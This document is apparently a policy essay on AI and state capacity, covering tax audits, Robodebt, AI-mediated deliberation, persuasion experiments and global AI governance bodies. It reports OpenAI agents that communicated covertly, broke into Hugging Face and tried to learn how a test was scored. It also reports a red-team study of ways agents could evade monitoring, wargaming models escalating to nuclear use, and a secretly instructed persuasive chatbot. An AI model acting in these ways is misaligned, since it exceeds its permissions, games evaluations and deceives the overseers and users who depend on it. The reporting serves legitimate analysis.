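Governments use information technology every day, far more than nano, geo or bio technologies. Officials use AI to choose whom to audit, and diplomats use it to prepare for talks. Campaigners and attackers use it too. Researchers have tested several of these uses in randomised experiments, so the evidence is better than for geoengineering, which nobody has tried at scale.

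### Choosing whom to audit

Tax is a good test of state capacity, because governments need revenue for almost everything else and researchers can count the results in money.

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment covering a full year of Senegal's tax audit programme. Inspectors chose half of the firms to audit, and a risk-scoring formula chose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the formula's audits than their own, and the formula's audits detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The formula was simpler than modern AI, but the researchers calculated that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The inspectors were experts, and the tax records left a lot out.

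Algorithms choose audits better when they have fuller tax records. Economists who had the tax returns of every sole trader in Italy estimated that replacing the least promising tenth of audits with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 39%. Senegal's result, by contrast, was measured in the field.

Tax authorities also have to act against the evaders they find. The IGC, a research centre that advises governments in poorer countries, describes how Ecuador's tax authority identified clients of "ghost firms", fake suppliers that sell fraudulent deductions. Within three months those clients had made back payments of $20.6 million, an 81% increase. The IGC cites this as a sign of the revenue that better detection could bring in. It contrasts Ecuador with India, where accurate flags did not necessarily lead to more enforcement.

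*Statehood Without Capacity* (Spruk, 2026) gives a general reason for such differences. An effective state needs control of force, revenue, administration and credible law, and an improvement in one is worth more when the others are strong. Spruk does not discuss AI, but the reasoning applies to software. Suppose AI raises the share of tax evaders that an office detects from 20% to 60%. An office that pursues 80% of the cases it detects would catch 48% of evaders instead of 16%. An office that pursues only 10% would catch 6% instead of 2%. Both triple their results, but the gap grows from 14 percentage points to 42, so a poor state can gain from the same tool as a rich one and still fall further behind.

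### Chatbots for officials, pupils and taxpayers

Chatbots improve some office work but make other work worse. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment in which public-sector staff with AI gave 17% better answers on a document-reading task, and their completion time improved by 34%. On a data-analysis task, their answers were 12% worse and they saved no significant time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the second result may be out of date. Still, a manager would have had trouble predicting which task would go badly.

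Some of AI's more encouraging results for poorer countries come from schools. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* draws on a synthesis of six studies of AI tutoring in five countries. On average, 30 sessions raised learning by about as much as half a year of ordinary schooling, and two of the larger gains came from Ghana and Nigeria. The Bank cautions that small pilots may overstate the average benefit. In Türkiye, pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse after losing access to it than pupils who had never had one.

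AI can also strengthen citizens in their dealings with the state. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, gave households a chatbot that helped them decide whether to appeal against their property tax. The share that appealed without hiring an agent rose from 41.4% to 50.5%, though some of the additional households might otherwise have paid an agent to appeal for them. The increase was smaller among disadvantaged households. The tax office may also have more appeals to decide.

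### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented failure of automated administration. From 2015, the country's welfare agency compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. Entitlement depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office had yearly totals, so the software spread each total evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The software would spread the income evenly, as A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person would seem to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits, and would have to disprove this with payslips that might be years old.

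In a 2019 court case the government conceded that it could not lawfully raise a debt on this basis. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

The software did little more than division, and a modern AI model might well have flagged that averaging made no sense for people with irregular work. But the main problem would have remained, because officials kept the scheme going despite legal advice against it and made the public prove them wrong. Although Australia had courts, legal aid and a press that could expose the error, stopping the scheme took about four years. A government with weaker courts could run a similar scheme for much longer, which would be a small step towards the despotic Leviathan.

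### What poorer governments can use

In its announcement of the report, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the World Bank suggests that AI could let poorer countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. They would not need to build large models, because small, cheap tools adapted to local conditions could help nurses, teachers and farm advisers, especially where trained people are scarce.

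Governments in low-income countries appear to use AI much less than those in high-income countries. The Bank used an AI model to search more than six million government contracts for purchases of AI that officials use behind the scenes, for instance to forecast floods or detect fraud. It found 11,156 such contracts in 40 high-income countries, or about 279 per country, and 338 in 19 low-income countries, or about 18 per country. Richer countries have bigger governments and may publish more of their contracts, so the true gap in use could be smaller.

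More than three-quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income countries that answered a World Bank survey called AI's limited ability in local languages an important barrier. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet.

Poorer governments also have little evidence to guide their spending. Researchers screened more than 280,000 papers for the Bank and found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care. Only 17 tested a tool for frontline staff with real patients in a setting with few resources and measured whether it caused any improvement in health, quality or cost. A health ministry that relies on a vendor's claims instead may struggle to leave once the vendor's system holds its data. The Bank adds that firms are selling below cost to win customers, so prices may rise after a ministry depends on the product.

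### The Habermas Machine

AI may also help people agree. Public deliberation is slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how an American consultation on who should get donated kidneys took 20 years to produce a widely praised set of rules.

In 2024 some of the same researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It tested a mediator that they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups took up questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question took about 15 minutes:

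1. Each person wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible statements of the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicted, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes in an election and showed the group the leading drafts, which the members then ranked themselves.
5. The members criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write a new set of drafts for another vote.

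Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups also became less divided. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, a modest lead. The AI's advantage in speed was much larger, since it took seconds and a human mediator took several minutes.

The method of counting votes matters as much as the drafting. If five people choose between two drafts, three who prefer the first will outvote two who detest it. An earlier version of the system could also choose the draft that was least bad for the most dissatisfied person. International bodies face the same choice, since majority voting lets large groups of states overrule small ones and consensus gives every state a veto. Governments would have to agree on a method before they could trust a machine to mediate between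 them. Diplomats also work under instructions from their governments, whereas the British participants could change their minds without binding anyone.

Later work has raised objections of principle. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that a system built to produce consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together without having to agree. Others fear that such tools make political conflicts look like technical problems. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that some groups are much less willing than others to accept AI mediation. An AI mediator could therefore produce better statements and still lose legitimacy with people who already feel left out.

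How much people are willing to read and write also limits how many can take part. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to get around this with AI representatives, which are much like digital twins of citizens. But people who never hear the other side's arguments themselves have less reason to accept the result.

### Small delegations and foreign-policy advice

Attendance at the yearly United Nations climate conference rose from 30,372 delegates in 2015 to 54,148 in 2024, and the number of official documents grew by 27%, according to UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants. GIZ, the German development agency, says that countries from the global South often send only two people.

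GIZ and three German ministries built the tool NegotiateCOP. *Small delegations, big impact*, from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), presents it as support for small delegations at the 2025 climate conference in Brazil. The need for the tool is clear, but only a comparison of delegations with and without it could show whether it changed what they achieved. Easier drafting may also lead large delegations to submit more text, which would use up some of the time that small ones save.

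Pedro Ivo Ferraz da Silva, a representative of Brazil's climate conference presidency, said in the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) that the presidency wanted AI to strengthen diplomacy without replacing it. Tests of AI as a foreign-policy adviser support that caution. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models played wargames, and all were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons. Newer models may behave differently, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites findings that recommendations vary widely between models, and that rewording the description of a crisis or rerunning the same scenario can change a model's decision.

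A large foreign ministry can put the same question to several models a hundred times and have experienced staff judge the range of answers. A small ministry that asks only once may mistake a chance answer for considered advice. It is therefore safer for small states to use AI for reading documents than for advice on strategy.

### Open and hidden persuasion

Elections give governments much of their legitimacy, and many people fear that AI could secretly steer voters. Two large experiments in 2026 seem at first to contradict each other.

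In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and leading AI models argue with volunteers about British policies. The volunteers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages for about 14 minutes. The table gives the change in agreement compared with volunteers who had chatted about something neutral.

| Persuader | Change towards the persuader's side |
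|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 to 14 points |

The AI won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered less than quantity because volunteers could rarely tell true claims from false ones. The AI also raised more than three times as much real money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

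When the researchers contacted volunteers again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

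The hidden campaign moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the hidden campaign's effect was just detectable and about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The hidden campaign had a tenth of the open conversation's effect, partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity explains only part of the difference. The secret instructions increased the share of people who encountered the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the hidden campaign should have had about half the open conversation's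 effect if a passing remark worked as well as a full conversation. Participants also noticed a difference in the chatbot, which they rated as more biased and were less willing to recommend.

This is fairly reassuring for those who fear that a company could quietly change its users' opinions. Outsiders can also check for such attempts by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers. But Velez and colleagues tested only a change of instructions, on one subject. A company that trained its model to persuade might change opinions more, and even a small effect could decide a close election.

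Bots that pose as people are more worrying. They hide who runs them but can argue openly and at length, so their effect could be closer to the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The operators would still have to keep strangers talking, and because the effect fades, they would do best to act just before a vote.

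Models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive. Cheap access could help a small charity or opposition party compete with richer rivals. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for, and most countries have no such company. An election authority in a poor country can test a foreign chatbot from outside if it has staff who speak the local languages, but it has little power to make the company change anything.

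### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Its Project Glasswing programme let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

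A company therefore led this response. Governments had decided which countries could buy advanced chips, which are also dual-use, but Anthropic itself decided who could use Mythos Preview. It did so a month after the Pentagon had formally called the company a supply-chain risk. The decision probably made many people safer, but they had no say in it.

Poorer states can benefit from Glasswing without being on the list. When a company repairs a widely used program, the repair protects everyone who installs it. But if other developers take about seven months to catch up, a ministry that updates its computers once a year may still be exposed when attackers have similar tools. Old or custom-made software may get no repair.

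### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

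Pessimists worry about small groups that want to do harm, but no person had ordered this attack. Deterrence could work only on the developer, through penalties for carelessness.

Private organisations again moved first. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and METR investigated it. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, then spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could have evaded that system. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, but it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. METR and Redwood Research could find these gaps only because OpenAI gave them access.

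The legal response came from one American state, California, which sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A court can demand documents that a voluntary investigator might never see, and a judgment could make other developers more careful. In early December, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most capable AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none had become law.

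California could act because OpenAI is based there. If the agents had broken into a hospital network in a poor country, that country's government would probably have had to rely on OpenAI to explain what happened and on a foreign court to award any damages.

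## Whether regional bodies and small groups are taking over from universal ones

If a foreign AI agent attacked a poor country's hospitals, the country could also ask other governments for help, through the United Nations, a regional body or a smaller group of states. If AI is weakening universal institutions, regional bodies and small groups might be able to do that work instead.

Small groups started work on AI earlier than universal bodies. Chesterman cites a United Nations count in which seven states had joined all seven leading AI initiatives and about a hundred had joined none. The first figure is weak evidence that small groups have taken over. It was almost inevitable, since one of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The second figure is more informative, because it means that at least half of the world's governments had no say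 in any of the initiatives.

Small groups can also change course quickly. A 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain led several countries to set up AI safety institutes. By 2025, Chesterman notes, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and that year's summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Many attendees thought the event was more like a trade show.

### What the United Nations produced in 2026

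In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for all governments, along with companies and other groups. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, but the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States is the strongest AI power, but it could not stop the panel because no state has a veto in the Assembly. The panel's findings are not binding.

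The panel published a preliminary report on July 1. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety, and the panel thought the most important difficulty was that good rules for AI depend on scientific evidence, but governments that wait for conclusive findings may miss their chance to prevent harm.

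On September 21, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its second publication, a brief on the incident titled *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to the brief, stopping this attack does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that keeping AI safe may no longer be only a question of how companies are run, and may now be one of collective security too.

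The UN's AI panel gives countries without their own AI experts a free assessment that no company or single government controls. Unlike a court, it cannot order a company to hand over records. It also needs to stay both credible to scientists and acceptable to governments. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

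The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). This was a much broader group than any of the earlier initiatives brought together, though some member states were still absent. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia acknowledged criticism of their absence at an event that the Global Network Initiative reported on.

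The Dialogue produced a summary by its two chairs and no commitments. The United Nations (2026) had described it only as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027 (Wang and Chen, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). Chesterman recalls that governments discussing new AI institutions at the United Nations in 2024 had "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. Secretary-General António Guterres has since proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in poorer countries.

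### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reports that Russia, Brazil and Serbia signed, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, but no major Western democracy did.

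SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, describes how WAICO should work. A Council of members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join, and the Council can admit others as observers. The organisation is supposed to train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the United Nations. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of communications authorities mostly from former Soviet states, adds that it will also harmonise technical standards. None of these functions involves inspecting or penalising members.

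WAICO is not fully operating yet. In early November, China became the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

To see how WAICO differs from existing institutions, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its planned design with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. (Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.) They scored how strongly each one emphasised certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores:

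orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The European Union's AI Act scored −2, the lowest possible score, and WAICO's plans scored +2. The two United Nations bodies, scored together, got 0. The index adds three principles and subtracts only two, so a body that gave full weight to all five would score +1 and seem to favour development over rights. This imbalance is too small to explain the four-point gap between the EU and WAICO, but it makes small differences between other bodies hard to interpret.

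Guey and colleagues conclude that no established global body combines WAICO's three main features: it is open to every state, it does not test members' political values, and it puts development first. There seems to be demand for such a body. Six of the eight Western-led initiatives in their sample got no points for helping poorer countries catch up in AI. More than 1,500 groups and governments sent views to the UN Dialogue. Governments put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

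Observers disagree about whether WAICO competes with the United Nations, whose secretary-general, Guterres, attended the signing. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 sees it as part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions that put state sovereignty ahead of human rights. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks that so far it mostly groups together AI projects China was already running with individual countries. Alvin Wang Graylin agrees with critics about China's intentions but thinks much of the planned work would fit well with Guterres's fund.

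China has promised to provide 5,000 training places over five years and to set up cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). If the places were divided equally among the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a small ministry significantly, but it would not be enough to build a national AI industry.

### What four regional bodies can enforce

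The European Union has the strongest regional rules. Its AI Act applies in all 27 member states and to foreign companies that sell there. Bans on a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue.

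The EU has also postponed a large part of the law. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments agreed to delay the rules until December 2027 for most of these systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Binding rules are therefore open to political pressure, as the EU's methane rules were, but changing them takes a vote held in public.

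The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Canada and Japan have signed it, as have European countries. It requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But each party can choose how to apply this to private companies, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence. It takes effect only once five signatories, including three Council members, have ratified it. Parties report to a conference of the parties, and the treaty doesn't provide for fines.

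In 2024 the African Union adopted a voluntary continental AI strategy that encourages its 55 members to write their own policies. ASEAN published a voluntary guide for companies the same year and later extended it to generative AI.

The table adds Guey and colleagues' scores for institutional structure, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

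| Body | Binding force | Machinery (0–5) | Staff and money | Dependence on foreign chips and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Law with fines | 5 | An AI Office of about 125 people in 2025, plus national regulators | High, though it has some model developers and the only maker of EUV machines |
| Council of Europe | Treaty without fines | 4 | A small secretariat | Varies, since the United States is a signatory |
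| African Union | None | 2 | Outside donors pay for most of its programmes | Almost total |
| ASEAN | None | 2 | A small secretariat that members fund equally, so the poorest limit the budget | High, though Malaysia and Singapore have large data centres |
| UN panel and Dialogue | None | 3 | 40 part-time experts and a small staff | Neither runs AI models of its own |
| WAICO | None on AI itself so far | 1 | Unclear | Members would rely largely on China, which still needs foreign chips |

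WAICO's score predates the signing. It now has a charter, a secretariat and a list of members on paper, so it would score at least 3. The EU's score describes the system for enforcing the AI Act, which is not quite the same as an organisation's institutional structure.

### Neighbours as nuclear inspectors

Regions have sometimes controlled a dangerous technology when the world as a whole could not. In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and both had built uranium enrichment plants in secret. Neither would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. But after both returned to civilian rule, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint inspection agency, ABACC. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants.

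Argentina and Brazil could do this because each mainly needed reassurance about the other. The arrangement also led them towards the universal system. Later in 1991, they and ABACC signed an agreement that brought in IAEA inspectors. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

Euratom, whose inspectors use AI to sift camera footage, is older than IAEA safeguards and has stronger powers in some respects. In 1990 the European Commission put a German fuel plant under outside administration for four months for breaking the rules on nuclear material. The IAEA could not have done this. But some other countries suspected that Euratom amounted to Western Europe inspecting itself, so the IAEA kept the right to verify Euratom's findings independently.

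States have also made whole regions free of nuclear weapons. Latin American governments signed the first treaty for a populated region in 1967, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Similar treaties now cover the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia. These treaties were easier to agree on because few countries in the regions had nuclear weapons to give up. South Africa had dismantled its bombs before African states signed their treaty. Iran and Egypt proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone for the Middle East in 1974, but governments have never agreed on one, and Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

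Members of a nuclear-weapon-free zone also need promises from states outside it. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all promised not to use nuclear weapons against the Latin American zone. South-East Asian governments signed their own treaty in 1995, but by 2025 none of the five had signed the equivalent promise to them.

These precedents fit AI poorly. Argentina and Brazil could control the danger by inspecting nuclear plants on their own territory, but most regions have no leading AI developers to inspect. South-East Asia could ban the training of the most powerful models without giving up much, but people there would still use models from California and Hangzhou. The closest match to ABACC would be an arrangement between the United States and China, which would not be a regional one.

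Regional rules work better on things people have to import than on things that cross borders on their own. The EU can require screening of every DNA order in its market, and a smaller region could do the same if suppliers wanted to keep its customers. But no region can keep out an epidemic or particles in the stratosphere.

### Rules that companies can avoid

The EU's main leverage over AI companies is its market of about 450 million people. Companies often find it simpler to follow European rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe, a pattern that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". But AI companies can also withhold products from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models, complaining that regulation there was unpredictable.

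An example with invented numbers shows why this matters more in smaller markets. Suppose an AI company must spend $50 million a year to follow one region's rules. It will comply if it earns $5 billion there, but leave if it earns only $40 million. If ten regions of the smaller size each had different rules, the company would leave them all. If they adopted the same rules and compliance still cost $50 million in total, the company would earn $400 million across the ten and stay. Small regions therefore have more to gain from common rules than large regions do, but they are less able to set them.

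Chesterman also expects companies to look for jurisdictions with looser rules where they can do the work, which puts pressure on governments to relax their own. Europe's delay to its high-risk rules is consistent with this, since the Commission presented it as help for European business. But the standards were also unfinished, which would have been a problem even without foreign competition.

Regions without the technology can still choose whose rules to follow. Reuters reported in 2023 that European officials had toured Asia to promote binding rules like their own, but that ASEAN was preparing a voluntary guide that suited companies better. Vietnam, an ASEAN member, still passed a binding AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk, much as the EU's does. Seven months later it also joined WAICO, through which a country with EU-style law can get training from Shanghai.

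It has less choice about the technology itself. In 2025 researchers at the University of Oxford found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries, and American and Chinese companies ran most of the centres. Blablová thinks WAICO may spread standards through Chinese models and infrastructure rather than through official documents. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model also inherits that model's safety testing and topic restrictions. She adds that some leading Chinese models have proved easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, though WAICO could encourage better testing.

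Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever China later decides. It would still depend on China for newer versions. Graylin and colleagues cite reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models. They also write that Chinese companies still train leading models largely on American-designed chips, accessed through partners abroad. WAICO's poorer members could therefore come to rely on a supplier that is vulnerable to American export controls.

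### Many bodies and no hierarchy

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a "regime complex", meaning a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same subject with no agreed order of authority. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 to describe the rules on plant genes. A 1983 undertaking treated these genes as the common heritage of humankind, but the 1992 biodiversity convention gave states rights over those in their territory. Trade rules that took effect in 1995 then required most countries to protect new plant varieties as intellectual property, so governments could cite whichever of the three agreements suited them.

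More than a hundred institutions already work on AI governance, according to a study cited by Guey and colleagues. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention, which prioritizes human rights, in 2024 and later joined WAICO, which prioritizes sovereignty and development. Georgia doesn't have to choose between them, and no higher body would resolve any conflict between their standards.

Maas hopes that overlapping institutions will learn from one another, which Chesterman calls a glass-half-full view at a time when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by a Chinese scientist and a Cambridge researcher, argues that AI's risks cross borders too easily for separate rules to work and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. It reports that recorded AI incidents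 rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but the figures come from a database built on news reports, so some of the increase must reflect greater press attention.

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies and campaigners take part in many forums, but states still set the agendas, negotiate the texts and decide how to carry them out. This is a reason to doubt that the large number of forums means states are losing control. However, his evidence comes mostly from non-binding agreements, where states have little to enforce, so it does not show that they could make a reluctant company comply.

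The monitoring of sanctions on North Korea suggests that both sides of this dispute are partly right. After Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel of experts in 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, formed their own team, which published its first report in May 2025. The overlap made the system more resilient, because the monitoring continued. But the new team represents only eleven friendly governments, so countries that distrust them can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a Security Council panel.

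Regional nuclear bodies avoid much of this problem because they have formal links to a universal one. The IAEA can check the work of Euratom and ABACC, so countries in other regions do not have to rely only on neighbours' checks of each other. But countries can still use a regional body as an excuse to avoid a stricter global standard. Argentina and Brazil have never accepted the IAEA's additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and in 2011 the main nuclear exporters agreed to accept an arrangement like ABACC as a substitute for the protocol for the time being.

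AI bodies have no comparable links. At the Shanghai conference in July, Graylin heard a proposal for modest ones, under which countries would keep their own laws but agree on common terms for AI incidents, a shared way of reporting them, and tests whose results everyone would recognise. Its supporters cited as a precedent a 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet warships exchanged standard signals to avoid collisions. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai also wanted an international standard for safety testing, perhaps under the United Nations, but they doubted that the United States would keep to an agreement.
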